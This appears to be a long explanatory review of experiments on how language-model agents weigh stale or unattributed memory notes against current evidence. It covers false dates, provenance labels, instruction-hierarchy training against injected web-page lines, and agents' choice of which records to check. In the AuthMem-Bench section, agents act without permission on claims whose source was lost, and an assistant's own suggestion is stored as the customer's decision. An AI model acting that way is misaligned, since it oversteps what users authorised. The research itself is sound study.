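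| 4B | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 8B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The smallest model did worst with the plain note, but the largest did worst at level 3, where its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. In one scenario, the prompt gave the current departure gate as B12, but a stale note with a newer date gave A4, and the 8B model sent the traveler to A4.

The paper also reports the first level at which a model's net harm is statistically detectable, which is the plain note for the 0.6B model and level 1 for the other three. Although the 1.7B and 8B models share that threshold, at level 1 the 1.7B model followed the note 43% of the time and the 8B model 2%.

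### Four features, sixteen versions

The levels change several features at once, so Hu and Ramachandran also ran a full factorial experiment, switching each of the four features on or off independently to make 16 versions of every Safety scenario. The effect of a feature is the average reliance over the eight versions that have it minus the average over the eight that don't.

| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
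|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its date is newer than the current value's | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
| It loses its "notes" label | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| It has an official-sounding source | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| It comes before the current value | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

A newer date makes the 8B model follow the stale note 56 percentage points more often. The date's effect is 33 points stronger on average in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones, a statistically reliable difference.

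The label matters at every size. A heading that identifies a line as a stored note gives the model a reason to prefer a value marked as current, and without the heading the two lines look alike. In the shop example, the model would lose that reason if the harness pasted "40 units in stock" into the prompt with no heading.

An official-sounding source has a small effect, about the same at every size. Hu and Ramachandran found something similar with MisBench, a set of questions paired with false passages. The rate at which each model followed the passages varied by at most 0.19 across all six writing styles, though a casual blog post was always the least persuasive.

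The effect of position reverses with model size: the smallest model follows the stale note more when it comes first, and the two largest follow it less. Hu and Ramachandran repeated the factorial on three Llama models and found no reversal. Position made no difference to the 1B model, and the 3B and 8B models followed the stale note less when it came first, by 0.12 and 0.25. If larger models generally lean toward the later text, the usual prompt order helps an agent favor fresh observations a little, because the harness loads notes at the start and adds tool results at the end. An agent that calls the inventory tool before opening its notes file sees them in the opposite order.

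The other effects also appeared in the larger Llama models. For Llama 8B, a newer date added 0.41, removing the label added 0.33, and an official source added 0.13.

### One day is enough

Hu and Ramachandran next varied how much newer the stale note's date was than the current value's. Reliance on the note jumped as soon as its date was one day newer, and larger gaps added almost nothing. The larger models read the dates correctly when tested, so they seem to apply a rule that the newest entry wins. The smaller models seem to apply it less consistently.

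Trusting the later-dated source is a good rule when the dates are true. If the shop agent had a stock reading from Thursday and a note from Friday, it should usually believe the note. The experiment counts this as an error only because the researchers had put a false date on the note, which the model had little way to know. The large effect of the date therefore shows vulnerability to false dates more than poor judgment about which source to trust.

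Notes could easily get wrong dates. Suppose an agent writes "40 units in stock" on Monday, and on Friday the harness compresses the conversation into a summary dated Friday. The count then looks four days newer than it is, and a correct reading of 0 from Thursday looks out of date. A harness can avoid this by storing the date of the original observation separately from the date of the note's last edit.

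Restoring the "notes" label removed the jump in this test, but the label can't cancel the date's effect in every setting. If it did, the date could matter only in the half of the factorial's 16 versions that lack the label, and its average effect could not exceed 0.50. At 8B the effect was 0.56, so a newer date must have misled the model in some labelled versions too.

### Two remedies

To see what would help, Hu and Ramachandran presented the same conflict in three ways. In the first, the stale and current items appeared side by side without labels. In the second, each item came with its source and date. In the third, the researchers deleted the stale item beforehand. The table gives the share of correct answers.

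| Model | No marks | Source and date on each item | Stale item deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7B | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4B | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8B | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Without metadata, the models did little better than guessing among three options, which is reasonable since they had little information to choose by. Metadata helped all of them, especially the larger two. The 8B model benefited here because it could use dates, which is also why a false date could mislead it.

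Deleting the stale item worked for every size, but the researchers knew which item was stale. A harness would need a rule, such as overwriting the stored count whenever the inventory tool returns a new one. That rule would also overwrite a correct note after a faulty reading. The batch check in the frozen-lake test and Chao and colleagues' CUPMEM also drop notes, and a model decides which ones.

A third remedy was to leave the stale note in place and mark the current item as authoritative. When the stale note's date was one day newer, the mark lowered reliance on the stale note by 0.42 at 4B and 0.33 at 8B, but by only 0.06 at 0.6B and not at all at 1.7B. A written instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes increased reliance. This is unsurprising, because the false date made the stale note the newest entry.

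### The effect is not specific to notes

Models might follow a stale note because they treat their own memory as special. Hu and Ramachandran tested this by presenting the same wrong item as a memory, a document or an earlier message. The 0.6B model followed it in 31% of cases as a memory, 62% as a document and 22% as an earlier message. For the 8B model, the rates were 3%, 2% and almost zero. Models therefore did not consistently follow a memory more often than a document, although every model followed a memory somewhat more often than an earlier message. The larger models rarely followed the wrong item in any form, so the test provides little evidence of how they would respond to a more convincing one.

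Letting the models reason before answering didn't reduce reliance, which rose from 0.92 to 0.99 for the 0.6B model and stayed at 1.00 for the 8B model. But Hu and Ramachandran ran this comparison in the Benefit suite, where more reasoning couldn't have revealed the right answer.

In all of these tests, the prompt gave the calendar's current value as a dated line of text, and the model never called the calendar. This could matter, because Varlamov and colleagues found that some models treat the same value differently as a tool result and as a passage. A model might give the value more weight if it had just called the calendar to get it. The experiment also doesn't test whether the models would have looked up the current value, and nobody has repeated the factorial experiment on the much larger models that companies deploy.

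### Summaries that drop who said it

Metadata can help only if it is still present when the agent reads the note. *When Memory Becomes Authority* tests whether it is, using the benchmark AuthMem-Bench. The benchmark concerns whether the agent has permission to act on a stored claim. Nothing in the prompt contradicts the claim, which may well be true.

The researchers started from 50 customer-service conversations about airlines, shops and phone contracts. They made pairs of versions that differ only in who supplies one fact. In one pair, a customer asks about a cancellation policy.

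1. In the first version, the customer adds that her home city is Asterhaven.
2. In the second version, she doesn't mention it. The tool result that gives the policy also includes a third party's report that her home city is Asterhaven, and she never confirms it.
3. A model turns each conversation into memories for later use.
4. Later, the customer asks for something that depends on her home city, without naming it. The agent may fill in Asterhaven if she stated it herself, but must not do so on the strength of the report alone.

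The other pairs use the same design with different kinds of claim. In one kind, the assistant suggests a setting that the customer neither accepts nor repeats. In another, a tool lists an available option that she never chooses. The benchmark has seven kinds of claim for each conversation, or 350 pairs in total.

The failure comes at the third step. A model may write "The user's home city is Asterhaven" in both cases, so the memory no longer shows who said it. The researchers tested seven language models with each of seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them modeled on existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model at least once dropped a source it should have kept. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one set of instructions, stored none of the unconfirmed claims.

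That count overstates how often the failure occurs. On average, the models omitted the unconfirmed claim in 74.0% of cases, stored it without its source in 17.8%, and stored it with the source in 8.2%. They therefore lost the source of about two-thirds of the claims they kept. For the assistant's own unaccepted suggestions, they lost the source in 47.4% of the cases they kept, so the agent's idea later appeared as the customer's decision. In the shop, the agent might suggest on Monday that the owner reorder blue mugs whenever stock falls below 20, and on Thursday read in its notes that the owner wants this.

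When the researchers marked the claim as something the model had to store, the model lost the claim's source in 55.8% of cases. When they also told it to record who said what and whether the user agreed, the rate fell to 9.9%, ranging from 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini.

To measure the consequences, the researchers gave the memory directly to a model that had to act. The table shows averages over seven models.

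| What the agent read | Acted without permission | Acted when it had permission |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The bare claim, with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare claim with a permission label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source in words and a permission label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The agents acted without permission in 50.3% of cases, about as often as they acted with it. The memory and the request were identical in both cases, so the information needed to tell them apart was lost before the acting model saw anything. A general warning made the agents act less often in both cases but did not help them distinguish between the two. Naming the source in words helped only a little.

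The labels worked much better. Each memory carried a label showing whether the claim came from the user, the assistant or a tool, and the prompt explained what each label allowed. An agent could fill in a protected detail only from the user's statements. When the models read the bare claim with a label, GPT-5.4 mini still acted without permission in 33.1% of cases, while the other six models did so in less than 2%.

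The researchers had supplied correct labels in that test, so they also tested automatic labeling. One model read the original conversation and identified the message each memory came from, and ordinary software converted the speaker's role into a label. Over the 350 pairs, the rate of unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the rate of authorized ones barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. These rates are lower than in the table because the memory writer had often left the claim out. The labeling has to happen while the original conversation still exists, because the speaker can't be identified from the claim alone.

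Permission labels don't show which source is accurate. AuthMem-Bench ranks tool output lowest because a tool can't decide what a customer wants, but the inventory tool is usually the agent's best source for the number of mugs on the shelf. A shop agent that used permission labels to choose between 40 and 0 could prefer the owner's remark from last week to today's count. It would need to know where and when each fact was obtained, as well as who may authorize an action.

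### How models learn to rank messages

A note also inherits the role of the message that brings it back. Developers train models to give some roles priority over others, mainly so that a line hidden in a web page can't override instructions from the company that runs the agent. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, introduced the approach. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a common ranking, with the system prompt first, followed by the user, the conversation history and tool responses.

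The training takes roughly these steps.

1. The developer collects prompts that contain messages in several roles.
2. In some of them, she adds an instruction in a lower-ranked message that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For example, *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes using Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they contradicted the system prompt.
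3. She leaves other prompts without a conflict, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore lower-ranked messages altogether.
4. She trains the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction where the two conflict. She can do this with example answers, with pairs of better and worse answers, or with a reward for each correct response.

OpenAI's researchers found that training a model to follow the ranking worked far better than stating it in a system message. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models follow the ranking, also found no noticeable improvement from such a message.

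The ranking does not include an agent's own notes. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers fix the role labels during training, so models learn fewer than five levels. The same note therefore ranks highest in the system prompt and lowest when the agent reads it through the memory tool.

The ranking is meant for instructions rather than facts such as a stock count, but *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* argues that no message is inherently an instruction or data. The same email, returned by a tool, may be information in one conversation and an implied request in another. Similarly, "40 units in stock" can be a fact to weigh or, for an agent deciding on an order, permission to accept it. The note's wording may affect how the agent treats it, since *Decision Context* (2026) reports that agents comply more with memories written as directives.

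### Moving the same text between roles

A clean test of whether a note's placement changes deference to it would keep one factual note and one contrary observation fixed, and move the note between the system prompt, a user message and a tool result. No such experiment seems to exist, though several have moved other kinds of text between these positions.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests how models respond to instructions. In one scenario, the operator's policy, the user, a tool result and a saved note each demand a different capitalization style for data field names, and the researchers record which one the model follows. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them with reasoning on and off, for 26 configurations in all.

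In one experiment, researchers moved only the operator's policy between roles. When they put it first in the real system message, the Qwen models mostly followed a later, lower-ranked line. The Qwen3 models followed the policy in 6–17% of conflicts, and the newer Qwen3.5 models in 12–42%. The two sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, followed it in 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank roles. The protection a role gives therefore varies considerably between models.

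When the task was to call a tool or write a file, agents followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was labeled text in a user message. The difference appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The message role may not be the cause, because the software also writes the tool descriptions into the system message, so moving the policy there also changed its position relative to them.

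When the user's instruction and the saved note shared one message, replies followed whichever came first 72–95% of the time, compared with only 23–63% when the two were in separate messages. At most 3% of replies mentioned any conflict. The note was always in a user message, so the study doesn't show how changing the message's role would affect deference to the note.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) also tested the same block of 160 rules in the system prompt and in the user's message. Placing the rules in the user's message worked better for Claude Haiku, by 6.6 points, and worse for Gemini Flash, by 8.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

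*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* placed a false color code for an item in different parts of Claude Opus 5's prompt and asked the model to give the item's code or abstain. When the false code appeared in an earlier message in the model's own turn, the model adopted it in none of 46 scorable trials across two runs. When it appeared in a tool result, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials in the first run and 7 of 24 in the second, four days later.

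This looks like evidence that a claim gains credibility once it returns as a tool result, but what the prompt had led the model to expect probably mattered more than the role. The prompt had told the model to retrieve a record, and only the tool result was a record. In a third run, the prompt announced two records, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and both appeared in the same message. The model then adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text.

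In one version of the first run, the tool result carried ten extra fields, one of which gave the record's status as "unchecked". The model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. It used a correct record in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the fields. The fields may have failed because, unlike the labels in AuthMem-Bench, they came with no rule about what the model should do with them. The model also had no contrary evidence, so following the record was reasonable.

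*The Compliance Trap* (2026) comes closest to testing an agent's memory. It gave agents the same conflicting memory either in the system prompt or at the end of each observation, and the harm was the same to within half a percentage point. But in the detailed results, agents with a persistent conflicting memory succeeded in only 1.3% of their tasks, which left little room for one placement to look worse than the other. The result still suggests that moving a bad memory out of the system prompt won't make it harmless. Helpful memories worked better in a prominent place.

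Position may explain some of what looks like an effect of role, since the system prompt is also the first thing a model reads. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) separates the two by putting the same paragraph of advice at the end of the system message, at the top of the user's message or after the answer options. The first two places are adjacent but differ in role, while the last two share a role but differ in position. As the title states, position mattered more.

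To find out where the shop agent's notes do the least harm, a developer would have to run that kind of comparison on her own model, putting the note's 40 in each place and always including the tool's 0. She might also have to repeat it after an upgrade, as *Decision Context* recommends for any choice about how memory reaches the model.

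## Experiments on whether agents look up the evidence behind a note

Most of the experiments so far put the correction in the prompt. In others, the agent has to take an action to see it. For example, the shop agent would have to call the inventory tool, which would return 0.

In a series of experiments from *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), agents inherited notes with provenance links and could open only a few of the source records before they had to decide.

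### A prohibition that no longer holds

In the main scenario, the agent plans growth experiments for an invented software company. Each episode has five steps.

1. On day 76, the agent receives six one-line notes from earlier sessions. Each has an id, the day someone wrote it, and a mark showing that its source is in the archive. According to one note, promotional pricing brought in 31% more new accounts, but renewals fell by 12 points, so the company should not repeat it.
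2. The prompt describes the company's problems. A competitor has launched aggressive prices, and fewer new customers are finishing the setup process. The agent can run one of five experiments, including promotional pricing and a simpler setup.
3. The agent names up to two notes whose source records it wants to see, and the experiment it intends to run.
4. The archive returns those records. If a newer record has replaced one of them, the archive returns the newer one too.
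5. On day 79, the competitor cuts its prices again. The archive now accepts no more requests, and the agent has to choose.

In half of the episodes, the prohibition on discounts still holds. In the other half, a re-analysis from day 68 has found that the fall in renewals was an error, and the company has approved discounts in response to price competition. The prompt on day 76 is the same in both cases, so the agent can discover the change only by opening the record behind the pricing note. Nakayashiki counted a decision as correct if it matched the current record, which meant choosing the discount where the company had withdrawn the prohibition and any other option where it had not.

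Nakayashiki also wrote a version of the pricing note that kept the good results but replaced the lost renewals and the prohibition with neutral remarks. The first run had 1,800 episodes on six models: Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6.

When the note ruled out discounts, the agents asked for its record in 20.1% of episodes, compared with 66.9% when the note left out that prohibition. In a second run with new wording, the rates were 23.1% and 72.9%. An agent that picked two of the six notes at random would open the record 33.3% of the time, so the agents checked the note less often than chance when it contained the prohibition.

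Where the company had withdrawn the prohibition, 116 of 150 decisions (77.3%) still followed it in the first run, and 74.7% did in the second. Nearly all of these errors came from agents that didn't open the record. In the first run, all 32 agents that opened it decided correctly, compared with only 2 of the 118 that didn't. In the earlier formula for false promises, c, the chance of looking, is therefore 0.21, and d, the chance of following the note even after looking, is zero. The formula then predicts errors in 79% of episodes, close to the observed rate.

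In the frozen lake task, GPT-4o often followed a stale note even when the correct map was in its prompt, but these agents stopped following the note as soon as they saw the new record. This was probably easy because the record included an explicit statement that the company had withdrawn the earlier finding.

Nakayashiki then kept the number of lookups at two but replaced one of the agent's choices with the pricing record. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In the other five episodes, the agents acknowledged the withdrawal but still chose the simpler setup. Reasons for such choices included distrust of a conveniently timed re-analysis, which is defensible, though the choice counted as an error.

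| Experiment | Correct when the agent chose the records | Correct when one lookup went to the right record |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Purchasing scenario, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |
| Three notes with prohibitions | 16 of 150 | 149 of 150 |

The table covers only episodes with a withdrawn prohibition. Where the prohibition still held, the extra lookup made almost no difference, because the agents were already right in 149 of 150 episodes in the first run. A later run tested whether it helped just to give the agent a record it hadn't asked for. Agents made 35 of 150 decisions correctly when Nakayashiki supplied an irrelevant record, 24 when the agent chose for itself, and 145 when it got the right record.

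The purchasing scenario concerned a cheap supplier that used to deliver late but had since improved. Its first version mistakenly combined a prompt that gave the company 3 days to replace a contract with a supplier record that described a six-week start. Many agents sensibly declined to switch, and correct decisions rose only from 38 to 130. Nakayashiki noticed the mistake after the run, reported the result anyway, and repeated the experiment with the sentence corrected.

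The forced lookup shows how much of the error came from the agent's choice of what to check with its two lookups. It can't serve as a remedy, because someone must already know which record matters.

### Whether the agents were wrong not to look

The agents' choice of records on day 76 may have been reasonable. The decision rule for checking justifies a lookup only if the result could change what the agent does. None of the agents with the withdrawn prohibition in their notes intended to run the discount at that point, and the competitor's second price cut, which made the discount more attractive, came only after they had used their lookups. The system prompt also described the notes as generally reliable. Nakayashiki accepts that the design doesn't show that the agents' choices were irrational on average.

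How often agents decide wrongly depends on how often prohibitions lapse, which the experiment fixed at one half. If only one in twenty had lapsed, agents with the error rates from the first run would decide wrongly about 4.5% of the time instead of 39%.

Leaving prohibitions out of notes so that agents check more would not help. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the note while it still applied, the agents decided against the record in 32 of 150 episodes, compared with one episode when the note included it.

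A stale prohibition may last longer than other stale notes, though. If the shop agent keeps accepting orders because of an old stock count, customers will eventually complain. But if its notes rule out a supplier for late deliveries, it will never order from that supplier or receive an on-time delivery that contradicts its notes, so only a deliberate check can correct the prohibition.

### More lookups, dates and a one-sentence rule

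Nakayashiki repeated the main test on ten more models, seven of them open-weight, from ten organisations. All ten decided correctly more often when they received the right record. The rate at which they opened it themselves ranged from 0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Tencent's Hunyuan HY3 to 88% for xAI's Grok 4.6. Unlike the rest, Llama 4 Maverick chose the discount about half the time when it hadn't opened the record, whether or not the prohibition held, so its errors had less to do with trust in the note.

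Nakayashiki also varied the number of lookups for the original six models. The last column shows how many percentage points the share of correct decisions rose when the models had to use one lookup on the pricing record.

| Lookups allowed | Agents opened the pricing record | Random choice would open it | Gain from the forced lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 |
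| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 |

The agents therefore ranked the pricing record below two or three others rather than avoiding it, and they checked it when they had lookups to spare. A deployed agent might have hundreds of notes and check only a handful, which would put it nearer the first rows. However, Nakayashiki never used more than six notes in these experiments, and a deployed agent can often make as many lookups as it needs if the delay and expense are acceptable.

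Nakayashiki next tried to steer the agents with dates. One version of the prompt gave the date of the latest record beside every note. The archive held a newer record for three of the six notes, including the pricing note, so an agent could see that something had happened since that note was written. The share of agents that opened the pricing note's record went from 19.3% without the dates to 15.3% with them, a difference that could be chance. The share for a note about the signup form, which the agents already opened often, rose from 61.3% to 77.3%.

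Hu and Ramachandran found that dates strongly affect which of two values a model picks when both are in the prompt. In this experiment, the agent had to use the date to decide where to look, and a date shows that a source has changed but not whether the change matters. The result may also understate the effect dates can have, because the prompt said the archive would return the original record. An agent that took this literally would have had no reason to expect a newer one.

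A one-sentence rule telling agents to prefer notes that state a limit or prohibition on one of the options worked much better. Nakayashiki tested it on a set of notes in which three contained prohibitions and only the pricing prohibition was out of date. With two lookups, the share of agents that opened the pricing record rose from 10.0% to 99.7%, and correct decisions rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. A rule of the same form to prefer the oldest notes changed neither figure.

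The single-lookup version is a harder test because the agent has to pick one of the three prohibitions to look up. The rule raised the share of agents that opened the pricing record from 0.3% to 43.7%, while a random choice among the three would have given 33%. Individual models ranged from 12% to 96%. So the rule gets agents to check prohibitions in general, but helps them little in finding the stale one.

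The near-perfect result with two lookups also depends partly on which note Nakayashiki made stale. The agents almost always chose the notes on pricing and on the setup process. They opened the third note with a prohibition, about referral rewards, in at most 4 of 300 episodes. If the referral prohibition had been stale, the same rule would have missed it nearly every time.

The effect of such rules can also depend on small details of wording. In *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents one lookup and added a line to the notes about which record to verify first. When the line contained only the id of the pricing note, Claude Opus 5 opened that record in 0 of 40 episodes. When the line described a record that could overturn an option the agent was not planning to take, the model opened that record in 40 of 40.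 Adding the id in brackets after the description reduced the count to 0 in one run and 2 in another. The GPT-5.6 models followed both the id and the description.

The effect of the brackets was smaller across 72 generated scenarios. The added id lowered the rate by 41.3 points for Claude Opus 5 and 82.3 for Claude Fable 5.1, but changed it by less than 9 points for several other models, including GPT-6 Astra. In a version that continued to a decision, the description led Opus 5 to act on the current record but made Fable 5.1 less likely to do so. Nakayashiki does not explain the mechanism. A developer who wants to use such a rule would have to test the exact wording on her own model.

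All of these experiments come from one author, Nakayashiki, who used AI tools to write the scenarios and much of the code. Nakayashiki fixed and deposited the designs of the later experiments before running them and released the individual episodes, so others can check the analysis, but they can't easily check the models. In the first run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened the pricing record in 76% of the episodes in which the prohibition had lapsed, but in a later run with the same setup it did so in 36%. Nakayashiki couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model in between. The main effect had the same direction in nearly every model and run, but the rates for individual models are much less certain.

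The scenarios also favor a large effect because the stale prohibition always covers the option that the new situation makes tempting. An agent that doesn't notice the prohibition is stale will therefore nearly always make the wrong choice. A stale note on a minor matter would do less damage, and these experiments don't measure how often real notes go stale in this harmful way.

### Testing what one already believes

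The agents mostly looked up the records behind the plan they already favored. In the later paper, Nakayashiki gave the agents descriptions of two plans and a line naming the active one. Switching the active plan by editing one character in that line changed how often the agents opened the pricing record by 78 percentage points.

Psychologists have described a similar habit in people since the 1960s. In an experiment by Peter Wason, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up" and tested it with sets such as 8, 10, 12. The experimenter said yes each time, because the actual rule was any increasing numbers. If they had tried a set that broke their own rule, such as 1, 2, 3, the experimenter would also have said yes, and they would have learned that their guess was too narrow.

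Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play this game with many different rules. In each round, a model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule, for up to 45 rounds. The researchers measured the ratio

I:C = tests that break the current guess / tests that fit it.

The experiment covered eleven model configurations, with reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a model counted separately. All eleven favored tests that fit their guess. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, the ratio of tests that did not fit its guess to tests that did was 0.14, so about one test in eight did not fit. It found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.66 and found the rule in 73%. Configurations with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

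Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. One asked the model to take a property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. The other asked it to track two complementary rules at once. On average, the prompts raised success from 42% to 56%. The six configurations that reasoned before answering had the same averages, but the two-rule prompt lowered success in three of the five that didn't. Fine-tuning on tests produced under the first prompt also helped, including on a different puzzle, so training can change the habit to some extent.

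Like the rule about prohibitions, these prompts ask the model to seek evidence that it would otherwise skip. But the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing cases that fit one's own guess is not always a mistake. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, such a test can refute the guess. Likewise, an agent that opens the record behind its own plan may find that the plan is no longer justified. The shop agent should check the mug count before it accepts an order for mugs, and can leave notes about other products for later.

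An agent with this habit never looks up the record behind a note that prohibits an option, because it never forms a plan that depends on that option.

The number game is only indirect evidence about notes. Its models had no stored text to rely on, and a test used up one of 45 rounds but had no other penalty. Jhaveri and colleagues leave the study of agents that plan and use tools to future work. Their result is also about which evidence a model collects, whereas the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues found in GPT-4 was about which passage it believed.

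### Following a lesson back to the run it came from

Nakayashiki's notes were correct when written, but agents also store lessons that were wrong from the start, because they usually know only whether a past task succeeded and have to guess why. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how such lessons affect agents and whether access to the lessons' sources helps.

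Researchers collected 355 cases in which an agent had solved a task in all three attempts without notes but failed it with notes. The notes came from five memory systems, including the researchers' own. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and judged the cause.

| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a lesson that was false | 70 |
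| The agent applied a sound lesson to a task it did not cover | 41 |
| The agent misread or stretched a sound lesson that did apply | 45 |
| The agent followed a sound lesson when its notes held a better one | 28 |
| No link to any lesson | 171 |

In one case, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp in a simulated house. Its notes contained a false lesson that such tasks end once the lamp is on and the object is anywhere beside it. The agent turned on the lamp next to the vase and stopped, but the simulation required it to hold the vase. The log behind the lesson already showed this, because that run had ended only when the agent picked up the object.

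A customer-service agent had a correct note that it could change the items in a pending order only once. It wrongly inferred that it could change other things, such as the address, as often as it liked. Opening the note's source would help less here, because the note was true and the error was in the agent's inference.

The 171 cases with no link illustrate that agents vary from run to run. When the researchers reran the agent without notes, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved, so some of the failures that appeared with notes would have occurred anyway. The judge also relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may not show what led to an action.

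Lee and colleagues then built WikiTrace, a memory system that links lessons to their sources. A model reads the log of each past task, summarizes why the task succeeded or failed, and extracts up to three lessons, each linked to the summary and the full log. On a new task, the agent receives all the lessons at once. Its instructions are to open the source when a lesson lacks a needed detail, comes from a failed task, or disagrees with another lesson, or when an action fails.

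Even with those instructions, the agent often didn't open any source. In three simulated text worlds, which involved household chores, science experiments and crafting in Minecraft, it opened at least one source in 22% of its runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Easy tasks were those the agent had solved every time without notes, and hard ones were those it had never solved. Opening a file didn't use up any of the agent's limited moves, though it did add text to process.

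The agent's stated reasons for these lookups were mostly practical. The judge attributed 28% to something in the task blocking the agent's plan, 38% to routine checks of how an earlier run had gone, and only about 8% to doubt about a lesson. So the agent usually went to the source for help with a problem or for a procedure to copy, and it had little reason to check a lesson that looked plausible.

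Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with an agent that received the same lessons but no links and no instruction to follow them. The table shows results averaged over eight sets of tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model.

| Notes | Average score | Failed tasks it usually solved without notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% (on a rerun) |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links | 90.2 | 4.5% |

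The links added 3.2 points on average, a little under half of the 7.5 points that the lessons themselves added. They also halved the number of failures that the judge attributed to false or misapplied lessons, from 26 to 13. The agent with links cost 1.17 times as much per task. With a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, the links added 1.8 points on three of the task sets.

The researchers credit these gains to access to the source runs. But the agent with links was also instructed to question its lessons, and it outscored the agent with lessons only by 0.6 to 12.4 points even in runs where it opened no source. It also reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs, so the instruction alone may have made it more selective. Testing an agent with the instruction but no links would separate the two effects, but the researchers don't report such a test. Comparing runs with and without a lookup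 doesn't isolate the effect of looking either, because the agent itself decided when to look.

When the agent opened a source, it changed its plan in 43% of those runs, and in 24% it corrected or overrode a lesson. These percentages are rough, because the judges often disagreed about a source's effect. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure worked, and completed the task. The agent with the same lessons but no links to the runs behind them followed the wrong lesson and failed.

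Lessons from failed runs helped the most but also did the most harm. On the crafting and science tasks, memory built only from failures gave higher scores than memory built only from successes, but it also made the agent without links fail more than 9% of the tasks it usually solved. With links, that figure fell from 9.3% to 7.1% on the crafting tasks but only from 9.4% to 8.9% on the science tasks.

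WikiTrace's links lead to records of past runs, so they can expose a lesson that misdescribes the run it came from. These tests contain no stale notes, because the rules of the simulated worlds don't change between the past run and the new task. In a changing world, a link to the source can make a stale note look well supported. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a genuine booking confirmation remains traceable after someone has cancelled the booking.

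Nakayashiki's archive avoided this problem because it returned the newer record along with the old one, so a single lookup was always enough to discover the change. Few systems would return both unless someone had recorded that one replaced the other.

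## Reports from long-running agents

The experiments described so far last minutes, and the researchers know in advance which note is false. People who run agents for days or weeks have published reports based on the agents' messages, notes and tool outputs. These reports can show how an agent kept acting on a false claim while its tools returned evidence against it, but not how often this happens, because people tend to write up the runs that went strangely. They also seldom show that a note caused the failure. That would take a second run from the same point without the note. Sun and Zhang could do this in FrozenLake, but nobody seems to have done it with a run of several weeks.

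### An item that the game did not contain

On March 28, 2025, independent developer Joel Zhang began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy game in which the player explores a region and trains creatures for battles. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, the agent finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours.

The agent's prompt contained several kinds of stored text. The harness replaced the conversation with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000. The agent also kept three main goals and several lesser ones, such as contingency plans. The harness recorded each explored tile on a map, using data from the game's memory. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and criticized the first one's play, partly to catch false claims.

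At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini several times set itself the goal of getting the TEA, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

The error therefore began with Gemini's prior knowledge of the remakes, which it applied to the original game. Zhang's second run, which started on May 22, supports this. Its prompt told Gemini to act as a player new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Several false claims from other games did not recur, and the agent finished in 406.5 hours. But the second run also used a newer version of the model and the finished harness, so the prompt may not fully explain these results. Google's researchers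 add that the prompt may have kept Gemini from using some helpful knowledge.

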